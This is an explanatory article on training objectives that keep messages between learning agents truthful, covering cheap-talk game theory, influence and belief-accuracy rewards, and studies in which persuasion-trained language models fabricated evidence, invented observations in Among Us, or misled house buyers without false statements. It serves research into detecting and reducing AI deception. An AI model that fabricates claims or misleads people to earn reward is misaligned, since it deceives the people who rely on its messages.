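# Training objectives and mechanisms that keep learned communication truthful

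## Why learned messages can stop being truthful

Software agents that work on a common task often hold different information. One agent observes something that another cannot and sends it a message, and the other acts on that message. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains several such agents together, programmers usually leave the meaning of the messages open, and the agents develop a meaning for them during training. This can work well when the agents' rewards coincide. When the rewards differ, the informed agent can sometimes earn more by misleading the other, and training then reinforces the misleading messages. Economists and computer scientists have proposed many remedies, including different rewards, random audits and published disclosure rules that the informed agent cannot later break. These remedies are easier to compare on a version of the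 problem small enough to work by hand.

The sender is the agent that holds information and sends a message, and the receiver is the agent that reads the message and acts.

### How an agent learns what to send

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Sending a message is one of these actions. Nobody shows the sender examples of correct messages, and the reward has no term for whether a message is true unless a designer adds one.

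Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analyse a sender that learns by Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind. The sender keeps a table with an entry Q(x, m) for every state of the world x and every message m. The entry is a running estimate of what sending m in state x earns. After the sender has sent m in state x and collected a payoff u, it revises that one entry:

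Q(x, m) ← (1 − α) Q(x, m) + α u

The learning rate α is the weight on the newest payoff. The sender picks each message with a probability proportional to exp(Q(x, m)/τ), so the smaller τ is, the more often it picks the message with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks at random instead, so that it keeps trying messages with low estimates.

Suppose that in some state a false message always gets a reward of 1 and the true one gets 0, that both entries start at 0, and that α is 0.1. After ten trials of the false message, its entry is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. With τ at 0.2, the sender now chooses the false message about 96% of the time, not counting its random picks. The random picks matter because they eventually lead even a sender that starts out entirely truthful to try the false message and record the reward. Deception in the full sense means intentionally causing another agent to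 hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. It is debatable whether a table of ten or twenty numbers can intend anything, but the receiver is misled either way.

### Cheap talk, equilibrium and babbling

The economist Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such talk does not affect payoffs directly, but Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that it affects them indirectly because people respond to what they hear. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains in machine learning terms that the reward does not depend on the message itself, so the sender can learn only from what the receiver does next.

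An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's graduate course at MIT (2024) gives three conditions for equilibrium in games with messages. First, the sender uses only messages that serve it best, given how the receiver responds. Second, the receiver acts in its own best interest, given what it believes after each message. Third, those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the sender's actual strategy. Truthfulness tends to fail the first condition, because a false message may serve the sender better. A mechanism is incentive compatible if, under stated assumptions, reporting truthfully is each agent's best strategy, and much of the work on truthful communication is a search for such mechanisms.

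Every cheap-talk game has at least one equilibrium, called babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. A sender who will be ignored loses nothing by sending noise, and the receiver is right to ignore noise. Babbling is an equilibrium even when nobody has a reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, a job applicant who will be happiest in whichever of two posts suits her real ability, so she can tell the firm her ability and be believed. They call babbling absurd for people who share a language, since people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask what the speaker might gain by misleading them.

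Agents that start with arbitrary symbols have no established meanings to rely on. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) observe that a sender's early messages are mostly random, that this can quickly destroy the receiver's trust, and that once the receiver ignores the channel, neither agent can restore communication alone. If the channel carries no information at the end of training, the cause is therefore ambiguous. Agents with a common interest may have failed to find a code, in which case a better starting point or a different training procedure could help, while agents with opposed interests may have had no informative equilibrium to find.

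### True statements, informative messages and accurate beliefs

People use "honest communication" for at least three separate things. Take a professor who writes to an employer about a job candidate.

The professor might write that the candidate is either strong or weak. This is true, but the employer learns nothing from it, so an employer who wrongly believed the candidate was strong will still believe it.

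Or the professor might call every strong candidate weak and every weak one strong. These letters are literally false but fully informative, because a reader who knows the code can recover everything the professor knows. A new employer who takes the letters literally will believe the opposite of the truth. Farrell and Rabin give the example of the modern Greek word for "yes", "ne", which American visitors can mistake for "no".

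The employer can also form an accurate belief without the letter's help. If the professor calls every candidate strong, but the employer has already seen a weak candidate's exam results, the employer can still be right about that candidate even though the letter is false and uninformative.

A message is truthful here if its content, as the receiver ordinarily reads it, matches what the sender has observed or believes. The definition depends on the receiver's reading because training can give the same signal different meanings. When Lin and colleagues trained a professor and a recruiter from different random starting points, the professor came to use the signal 1 for strong candidates in some runs and 0 in others, and the recruiter understood it each time, so neither code is a lie. An honest mistake isn't a lie either. A professor who misjudges a candidate writes a truthful letter, even though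 it leaves the recruiter with a false belief.

Common measurements of learned communication do not show whether messages are truthful. Garrido-Merchán describes two: positive signalling (messages depend on the sender's private information) and positive listening (the receiver's actions depend on the messages). Both can be high while the sender misleads a receiver that has not yet detected the deception.

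### The letter game

The running example also uses the professor and the employer. One candidate in three is strong, and only the professor knows which ones. The professor writes a letter that either recommends the candidate or does not, and the employer then decides whether to hire. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong candidate, loses 1 by hiring a weak one and gets 0 for not hiring. The professor gains 1 for every hire, strong or weak. Lin and colleagues use these numbers, and so does *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026).

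Without letters, hiring a candidate is worth an average of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3 to the employer, so the employer hires nobody. If the letters are truthful and the employer trusts them, it hires the strong third of the candidates, and each side averages 1/3 per candidate.

When the employer trusts the professor, a truthful letter about a strong candidate earns the professor 1 and a false one earns 0. For a weak candidate, these values are reversed. Truthful reporting is therefore not incentive compatible, and because two in three candidates are weak, the professor is tempted to lie in most letters. A professor who recommends everyone earns 1 per candidate for as long as the trust lasts, while the employer averages −1/3. If the employer comes to expect this, they go back to hiring nobody, and both get 0.

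| Letters | Employer's response | Professor's average | Employer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Hires on recommendation | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommend everyone | Still hires on recommendation | 1 | −1/3 |
| Recommend everyone | Hires nobody | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is an equilibrium, and no other choice of letters gives an equilibrium with better payoffs. If one letter led to a hire more often than another, the professor would send it for every candidate, so all the letters in use must give the same chance of a hire. The employer hires only if the candidate is at least as likely to be strong as weak. Only one in three candidates is strong, so at least one letter must go to candidates who are more likely to be weak than strong, and the employer hires nobody with that letter. The chance of a hire must therefore be zero for every letter. Wolitzky states the general rule that if the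 sender always wants the same one of two actions, all equilibria are uninformative.

The professor is worse off too, ending with nothing instead of the 1/3 per candidate that truthful letters would have brought. This happens because an employer has no reason to believe a promise of honesty from someone who will gain 1 by breaking it. When Lin and colleagues trained the pair with an ordinary policy-gradient method, which adjusts each agent's policy to raise its own reward, the agents ended up at this outcome, the worst for both.

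Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. That is some reassurance about people, but much less about an agent whose policy was shaped only by this reward.

### How much a biased sender can convey

The letter game is an extreme case because the professor wants the same thing whatever the candidate is like. Many advisers want roughly what the decision-maker wants, but somewhat more of it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what such an adviser can credibly say.

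In the standard version of their model, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees θ. The receiver chooses an action y and loses (y − θ)², so the receiver wants y to match θ. The sender loses (y − θ − b)², so the sender always wants y to be higher than θ by b. Both sides know b, which is called the sender's bias.

Exact truth-telling cannot last, because if the receiver believed every report, the sender would report θ + b and get its favourite action. But the lecturer in a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare recording shows that the sender may still be able to report which of two ranges contains the state. The sender says "low" when the state is below some cutoff t and "high" when it is above, and the receiver responds with the middle of the reported range, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. A sender who sees exactly t must be indifferent between these two responses, so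 its favourite action, t + b, must lie halfway between them, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

For b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the receiver's two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A sender at 0.2 wants 0.3 and prefers the honest "low", because the only way to exaggerate is to say "high", which would push the action too far, to 0.65.

With more than two messages the same indifference condition applies at every boundary, and it makes each range longer by 4b than the one below it. If the lowest range has length ℓ, then N ranges have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, the number of distinguishable messages N can be at most the largest integer for which

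2bN(N − 1) < 1.

An equilibrium with N distinct messages requires 2N(N − 1)b < 1, where b is the sender's bias. At b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the limit is two. Halving the bias to 0.05 allows three. At b = 0.25 or above, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information about what the sender knows.

Coarse messages leave both sides worse off than full truth would. With b = 0.1 and two messages, the receiver's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 under babbling and 0 under full truth. The sender's loss is always 0.01 higher than the receiver's. If the receiver could trust the sender to tell the full truth, the sender would lose 0.01 instead of 0.041, but the sender's readiness to exaggerate prevents that trust.

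The sender never says anything false in this equilibrium. It says "The state is above 0.3" only when that is true, but its bias makes its messages less precise. Garrido-Merchán concludes that giving two agents with conflicting rewards a wider channel will not produce finer communication, because the bound depends on the bias b and not on the size of the vocabulary. He calls this a hard limit that no architecture can exceed, which seems too strong for agents that are still learning. The bound applies to equilibria, and Calvano and colleagues found in simulations that a biased sender that is still learning can keep changing its code and convey more than any equilibrium allows.

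### What a designer can change

The letter game goes wrong under particular assumptions, and a designer of artificial agents often has the power to alter them.

The most direct way to keep messages truthful is to change the reward. If the designer adds the employer's payoff to the professor's, a weak hire is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to the professor, who then neither gains nor loses by lying. To make truth strictly better, the designer has to give the employer's payoff a weight above 1. The designer can also base a reward on the message itself, or on what the receiver comes to believe.

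A second possibility is to use a path-specific objective, which keeps the reward but counts only the effects of a message that travel along permitted causal paths. If a professor's reward excludes every effect that passes through the employer's beliefs, the professor gains nothing by distorting those beliefs.

Checks remove the assumption that nobody can verify a claim. A false recommendation gains the professor at most 1, so an expected penalty above 1 per false letter deters it, if someone can later establish which candidates were strong. Memory can offset the same gain with a later loss. An employer who meets the professor only once can do nothabout a bad letter, but one who remembers how earlier recommendations turned out can stop hiring the professor's candidates. The professor then loses the 1/3 per candidate that continued trust would have brought.

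Finally, the sender can commit to a rule for its messages before it learns the state. The professor can then no longer decide what to write after seeing that the candidate is weak. Commitment makes the letters credible but not necessarily truthful, because a self-interested professor who chose the rule would pick one that still recommends some weak candidates.

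## Rewarding a sender for changing what the receiver does

When a receiver ignores the message channel, the sender cannot learn to send better messages. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed one remedy in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*: an influence reward, which gives the sender extra reward when its message changes what the receiver does. This can get agents communicating, but it rewards false messages as readily as true ones.

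### How the influence reward works

The calculation rests on a counterfactual: how would the receiver have acted if the sender had sent something else? For every message the sender might have sent, the training program works out the probability of each of the receiver's actions. It then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the messages that the sender uses more often. The sender's reward is the gap between the receiver's probabilities after the actual message and this average. Jaques and colleagues usually measured the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

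c(m) = Σₐ p(a | m) ln [ p(a | m) / p̄(a) ]

Here p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after message m, and p̄(a) is the average of that probability over possible messages. The sender's total reward is αe + βc, where e is its ordinary task reward and the designer chooses the weights α and β.

In the letter game this sum has two terms, one for hiring and one for not hiring. Suppose the employer hires with probability 0.9 after a recommendation and 0.1 after a letter without one, and the professor sends the two letters equally often. The average probability of a hire is then 0.5, and a recommendation earns the professor

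0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

A letter without a recommendation earns the same reward, because it moves the employer just as far in the other direction. If the two letters led to hires with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each would earn only 0.02. Under babbling, the employer ignores the letters and each earns nothing, which is why the reward can help a channel to form.

### What it achieved in two social dilemmas

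Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two video-game worlds, each with five agents that earn a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where few are left, so greedy picking depletes the supply. At each step, every agent also sent one symbol to the others. The agents learned how to move using only their apple rewards, while the influence reward trained only their choice of symbols.

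Agents with both the channel and the influence reward earned a final group reward of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for ordinary agents without a channel. Agents that had the channel but not the influence reward learned more slowly and did worse for most of training. An earlier method, which penalises agents for unequal rewards and requires them to see what the others earn, scored higher than the influence method in Cleanup (275) but lower in Harvest (750).

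The argument that this influence was benign is that the receiver can ignore messages. Its movements are rewarded only for collecting apples, so it should learn to disregard messages that don't help it find any. Jaques and colleagues observed that listeners "selectively listen to a speaker only when it is beneficial". Influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages being useful, but agents that have learned well may simply be better at both listening and collecting apples.

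The experiments were also a weak test of honesty. In Cleanup, the best-performing setting gave the reward from apples no weight in training the symbols. A sender trained this way gains nothing from steering the others towards one action rather than another, so it lacks the professor's motive to lie. The agents also met repeatedly, so the others would stop listening to an unreliable speaker. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that lying might benefit the speaker in one-off encounters.

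Lin and colleagues think the remark about selective listening suggests that the influence reward is missing something. They think a sender needs obedience constraints, which ensure that the receiver does at least as well by following a message as by doing something else. The influence reward has no such constraint, so the receiver has to protect itself.

### Why a false letter earns as much as a true one

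The formula for c(m) does not include the candidate's ability. With the numbers above, the professor earns 0.37 for recommending a candidate, whether strong or weak. The professor would earn the same reward if they reversed the code and the employer had learned to read it that way.

An employer who learns from experience is only partly protected. Suppose the employer will follow the letters as long as doing so benefits it on average. When it always follows them, the influence reward for a letter is −ln f, where f is the share of candidates who get that letter. The average reward peaks at 0.69, when the two kinds of letter are equally common. Truthful letters recommend only one candidate in three and average 0.64. A professor rewarded only for influence can therefore do better by recommending every strong candidate and a quarter of the weak ones, which adds up to half of all candidates.

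A third of these recommendations are false, but the rest are for strong candidates, so the employer still gains by hiring everyone recommended. It averages 1/6 per candidate instead of the 1/3 that truthful letters would bring, and it has no reason to stop reading the letters. If the professor also keeps its usual reward of 1 per hire, the professor has a motive to recommend still more weak candidates. Selective listening keeps out messages that are worthless on balance, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining messages are true.

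### Helpful lies and later decisions

A designer might try to fix this by rewarding the sender only for influence that improves the receiver's choices. That removes the conflict of interest but not the lies. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) showed this by simulating speakers designed only to help. These speakers were formulas for choosing messages, not trained agents.

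In a task studied by Sumers and colleagues, a listener picks one of three objects. Each object is worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The speaker knows all the values but can send only one message, such as "blue is worth −2". The listener takes the message literally and then tends to choose whichever object looks best. The researchers averaged their results over all 84 possible sets of three drawn from nine objects.

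They compared a speaker that aims to give the listener true beliefs, one that aims to make the listener choose the single best object, and a combined speaker that aims for the highest average reward from the listener's choice. In one simulation, the last two speakers considered only the three objects on offer, and in another they looked further ahead and considered all nine.

| Speaker's aim | Objects considered | Truthful messages | Listener's reward in the present choice | Listener's reward over all choices |
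|---|---|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | Not relevant | 100% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Best single object | The three on offer | 33% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Highest average reward | The three on offer | 36% | 1.28 | 0.522 |
| Best single object | All nine | 44% | – | 0.748 |
| Highest average reward | All nine | 53% | – | 0.949 |

The speakers that considered only the present choice more than doubled the listener's immediate reward, and about two-thirds of their messages were false. For example, circles are worth 1, but when a circle is the best object on offer, the false message "circles are worth 2" does no harm in that choice and makes the listener more likely to take the circle.

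The listener goes on believing the falsehood, which can lead it to choose badly later. Suppose it has to choose between a circle whose colour adds nothing, worth 1 in all, and an object that it correctly values at 1.5. It will tend to take the circle and lose 0.5. The speaker picked the falsehood to suit one set of options, and there is no reason for it to suit the next, whereas a true value stays accurate for any set of options.

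The speaker that aimed only at true beliefs was not very useful, however, because it picked a true fact at random and might describe blue objects to a listener who had none to choose from. When Sumers and colleagues removed the randomness from the speakers' choices, the speaker that aimed at the best single object on offer lied more than half the time, yet its listener earned 0.690 over all choices, compared with 0.539 for the truthful speaker's listener. The best result, 1.28, came from the combined speaker when it considered all nine objects, and that speaker was always truthful. An objective based on the receiver's actions can therefore lead to honesty, provided that it covers enough of the decisions the message will affect.

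### Language models trained to persuade

Recent work on language models uses rewards similar to the influence reward, but they reward the sender only for moving the receiver towards the sender's target belief or choice. The training setups also usually lack the protection that Jaques and colleagues relied on, because the receiver is a fixed model that never learns from being misled.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They built a persuasion game from the records of London's Old Bailey criminal court. A small language model plays the prosecutor and gets a fixed list of evidence. A larger model plays a juror and states its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Because the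 evidence is fixed, a checker can identify any claim that goes beyond it.

When the juror started at a probability of 0.1, training for 100 steps raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, although nobody had told the models to make things up. The models also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two settings they hadn't been trained in. One weakness of the study is that the same model played the juror and checked the claims, so its blind spots could affect both the reward and the measurement.

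Wei and colleagues then analysed 8,800 conversations to see which tactics were associated with large shifts in belief. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but honest tactics such as logical argument also did well. Training favoured fabrication, although the sender could also have earned reward through honest persuasion.

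Some of this was not deception, if deception means causing a belief that the sender does not share. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their fabricated claims were in the evidence, the models sometimes said yes. They made this mistake more often as training went on, and more often when playing the prosecutor than when not. A persuasion reward can thus produce a sender that misleads others and also becomes less accurate about the facts.

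The effect looks smaller when training starts from a model instructed to stay truthful and rewards it for an audience's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on the versions the audiences preferred. Misrepresentation or disinformation rose in five of the six combinations of model and task. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. In sales, one model misrepresented products more often although its pitches barely became more popular, so the reward for lying cannot fully explain the increase.

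The pattern is similar with human receivers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. In one condition, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted effect. This selection added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of the open models and about one factual claim per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Conversations containing many factual claims persuaded people most, and few people could have checked two dozen claims in the nine minutes a conversation typically lasted.

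Two other studies do not establish that a sender rewarded for persuasion stays truthful. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small model on the receiver's movement towards a target opinion and nearly doubled its gains over several rounds, from 0.21 to 0.38 on a seven-point scale. They report that models relied mostly on evidence, credibility and impact, but they did not measure whether the evidence was true. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a model to succeed at selling a house and found that buyers' beliefs ended up about as far from the truth as before, at 0.44 on their scale compared with 0.42. But the model's success at the task fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the result does not show whether a model that had become more persuasive would stay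 honest.

Wei and colleagues also tried to remove the fabrication while keeping the persuasion reward. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued, even though the models' written reasoning referred to the rules. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic worked better. This penalty cut the number of such tactics by more than half, and reduced coercion more than distortion, but it also made the gains in persuasion much smaller. Training the models to recognise fabricated claims made them almost perfect at it, but they still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

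## Rewarding a sender for the accuracy of the receiver's beliefs

A belief-accuracy reward increases when the sender moves the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth and decreases when a message misleads the receiver, whereas an influence reward increases when the sender moves the receiver in any direction. To calculate the belief-accuracy reward, the training program needs access to the truth and a way to measure the receiver's beliefs, and the designer has to decide which beliefs to score.

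### How the reward works

Before the message, the training program asks the receiver how likely it thinks some statement is. It asks again after the message, compares both answers with the truth, and pays the sender for any fall in the error. Let b be the probability that the receiver gives to the statement, and let x be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. With squared errors, the reward is

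r = λ [ (b_before − x)² − (b_after − x)² ]

where the designer chooses the weight λ.

In the letter game, the statement is that the candidate is strong, and the employer initially assigns it probability 1/3. Suppose the employer trusts the professor completely, so its belief rises to 1 after a recommendation and falls to 0 otherwise. For a weak candidate, the squared error starts at 1/9. An honest letter reduces it to 0, giving the professor an accuracy reward of λ/9, while a false recommendation raises it to 1, giving a reward of −8λ/9. The accuracy reward is therefore λ higher for the honest letter, whatever the employer's initial belief. The designer can drop the first term and subtract λ times the squared error after the letter.

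A professor who falsely recommends a weak candidate then gains 1 from the hire and loses λ. Telling the truth is as good as lying when λ is 1, and better when λ is higher. This threshold rises with the value of a hire to the professor, so if a hire were worth 5, λ would have to be at least 5.

The required λ also rises if the professor can hedge. Suppose the professor writes that a candidate has an even chance of being strong, and the employer believes this and hires. If the candidate is weak, the letter still earns the professor the full 1, but the squared error is only 1/4, so λ must be at least 4.

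An employer who ignores the letters keeps a belief of 1/3 whatever the professor writes, so the reward doesn't depend on the letter and gives the professor no reason to be truthful. If the employer has learned a reversed code, in which "weak" means strong, the reward favours letters in that code because they leave the employer with accurate beliefs. One way to tie the reward to the ordinary meaning of words is to score the beliefs of a simulated receiver that takes each message at face value.

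In a longer conversation, the error after one message is the starting error for the next, so the rewards add up to the overall reduction in error. A sender therefore gains nothing by misleading the receiver and then correcting the mistake.

### Finding the imposter in Among Us

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of reward in a version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates share a small grid of rooms with an imposter, who knows everyone's role and tries to kill the crewmates. The crewmates cannot see what is happening around them while they do tasks. When somebody reports a body, the survivors each speak twice and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

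Before the discussion and after every message, the program queries each living crewmate for its vote and records the probabilities. B_t is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter at time t. A crewmate who has just spoken earns B_t − B_t′, where t′ is the time of the previous query. If three crewmates gave the true imposter 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 after it, B rises from 0.9 to 1.4 and the speaker earns 0.5. When the imposters train, they get the same reward with the sign reversed.

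Listeners who cannot understand a discussion will not change their beliefs for the right reasons, so Sarkar and colleagues trained listening separately. At each survey, the listening loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a crewmate gives to the true imposter.

The crewmates were language models with 1.5 billion parameters. Those trained with both the listening loss and the speaking reward won about twice as often as those trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of the improvement came from the listening loss, and Sarkar and colleagues describe the further gain from the speaking reward as "relatively small". Crewmates that had learned to listen tended to share their suspicions even when they weren't rewarded for it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training receivers than for rewarding senders.

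Crewmates could also form accurate beliefs without any useful discussion. When they all learned together, they sometimes settled on staying silent and voting out whoever spoke, since only the imposter did. Sarkar and colleagues stopped this by freezing one crewmate's policy, so that the others could not rely on a private convention.

### Why the crewmates invented evidence

The trained crewmates often named the right culprit, and some of their messages resembled real observations, such as seeing a player leave the room where the body lay. But Sarkar and colleagues found that the crewmates also "simply make up evidence" to get the true imposter ejected. In one of the published dialogues, Green puts the body in room (1,0) and accuses Red of killing Blue. The body was actually Purple's and was in room (2,0). Blue was alive and spoke next. Red was the imposter, and the crewmates voted Red out.

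The surveys measure only who the crewmates believe the imposter is. A false story that makes listeners more confident about the true imposter therefore earns the same reward as a true story with the same effect. False beliefs about where the body was or who had been standing near it don't reduce the speaker's reward.

The same thing can happen in the letter game when the candidate is strong. Suppose an honest account of the candidate's record would raise the employer's belief from 1/3 to 0.7, while an invented prize would raise it to 0.95. The squared error starts at 0.44 and falls to 0.09 with the honest letter, but almost to zero with the invented prize. The professor therefore gets a higher reward for lying, even though the letter's overall verdict is correct. The employer is left with a false belief about the prize, which can lead to a worse decision later, as false beliefs did for the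 listeners that Sumers and colleagues simulated.

The formula for B also encourages speakers to hide their doubts. A crewmate usually has only suspicions. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the imposter is Green and a 40% chance that it is Blue. If it passes on those odds and a listener adopts them, the listener's probability for the true imposter will average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it convinces the listener that Green is certainly guilty, the average is 0.6. Squared error would reverse this preference, because it penalizes the speaker more when a listener is certain and wrong.

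It's hard to tell how much of the invention was strategic. Sarkar and colleagues say small models may simply recall what they saw imprecisely, and many of the published messages are garbled enough to make that plausible. The reward would not have corrected either strategic invention or imprecise recall.

### Paying only for supported statements

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward that closes this gap. In its training game, two to four agents must pick the best of four options from a table of 20 ratings, each poor, average or good. Each agent sees only part of the table. The program calculates the probability that each option is best, given the ratings available to an agent. A message's value is the total fall in the other agents' surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability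 of the correct option. If a rating in the message raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, the message is worth two bits before some adjustments.

An agent could still invent a rating that happened to point in the right direction. A statement therefore earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker had evidence for it, either from its own part of the table or from another agent's report. Every statement carries a standard penalty of 0.01, and a fabricated rating carries an extra penalty of 0.04. An agent that faithfully repeats another agent's false report receives only the standard penalty, so honest mistakes reduce the reward much less than inventions do.

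True statements can also make a listener's beliefs less accurate for a while. If the best option has one poor rating, an agent that hears about that rating first will lower its estimate of the option. Chen and colleagues don't let the information reward for a supported statement fall below zero, so a speaker that reports such a fact loses no more than the standard penalty.

They trained three small language models this way and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks. One model with 8 billion parameters reached a combined score of 384, compared with 353 before training and 364 when the training rewarded only the team's final answer. In one task, its agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. These results measure teamwork, though, and the agents in the training game had no conflict of interest. When interests do conflict, an extra penalty of 0.04 is too small to deter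 a professor who gains 1 from a lie.

### Measuring how far a receiver has been misled

Abdulhai and colleagues, who trained the house-selling model, also proposed a measure of deception based on the receiver's beliefs. They call it belief misalignment. The world consists of k facts, and φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false. If bᵢ⁰ is the listener's belief about fact i at the start and bᵢⁿ is its belief after the speaker's n messages, then

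misalignment = (1/n) [ Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢⁿ| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ⁰| ].

A buyer who starts out wrong about two facts and is wrong about three after four messages has a misalignment of (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. A negative value means the buyer has moved closer to the truth. The reward is the misalignment with its sign reversed.

Belief misalignment detects misleading talk that contains no false statement. In one illustrative dialogue, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer wrongly concludes that it has one. The agent scores zero on a count of false or deceptive statements but high on belief misalignment.

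To check belief misalignment against human judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive the speaker was in 60 dialogues, 15 from each of four tasks. Belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.788, the highest of the five measures they compared. The second highest, at 0.738, was a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed, whether towards the truth or away from it. With 60 dialogues, the margin of error around 0.788 is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, which includes 0.738, so it isn't clear that comparing beliefs with the truth improved the match with human judgement.

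Some results also look odd. Abdulhai and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model had a higher misalignment score when told to be honest about a house (0.75) than when told to lie about it (0.47). They suggest that models instructed to be truthful may overcompensate with disclaimers. Alternatively, the measure may sometimes fail, since it relies on a language model to infer the buyer's beliefs.

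### What honesty cost the house seller

In the housing task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come to a viewing. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighbourhood. Abdulhai and colleagues trained some sellers to imitate example dialogues and others by reinforcement learning, using either PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps, or KTO, which learns from examples marked as desirable or undesirable.

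| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, for task reward and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO cut misalignment by 78%, but task reward also fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. That drop is hard to reconcile with Abdulhai and colleagues' claim that the improvement came "without significant sacrifice to task performance". Training for honesty may not explain the whole drop, because the seller that KTO trained only for task reward also ended at 0.40. The reinforcement learning itself may have made the sellers worse at the task.

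Supervised training on filtered dialogues seems to be the better trade-off. It roughly halved misalignment and lowered task reward by only 0.01. A designer who needs the lowest possible misalignment might still choose PPO, but the comparison doesn't show that the extra honesty requires losing as much task reward as PPO did.

It also leaves the question of λ open. The PPO seller appears to have had no task reward, so it never had to choose, like the professor, between a profitable lie and an honest letter. The KTO seller trained on both goals did have to choose, and it reached 0.29.

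The scores need careful interpretation because Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, while the raw scores in this task ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a buyer whose beliefs became neither more nor less accurate would score about 0.67. The ordinary model's 0.49 would then mean that its buyers ended up slightly better informed, on average, than before.

Dividing by the number of messages also makes the score depend on conversation length. A seller who corrects two false beliefs gets −1 if it takes two messages but only −0.25 if it takes eight, so PPO may have lowered the score partly by shortening conversations. Training also used the same kind of score as the evaluation, so a seller could have learned to get good scores from the language model that infers the buyer's beliefs. The human ratings only partly address this concern, because a measure that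 matches human judgement on ordinary dialogues can stop doing so once a model is trained to optimise that measure.

### Simulated receivers and real ones

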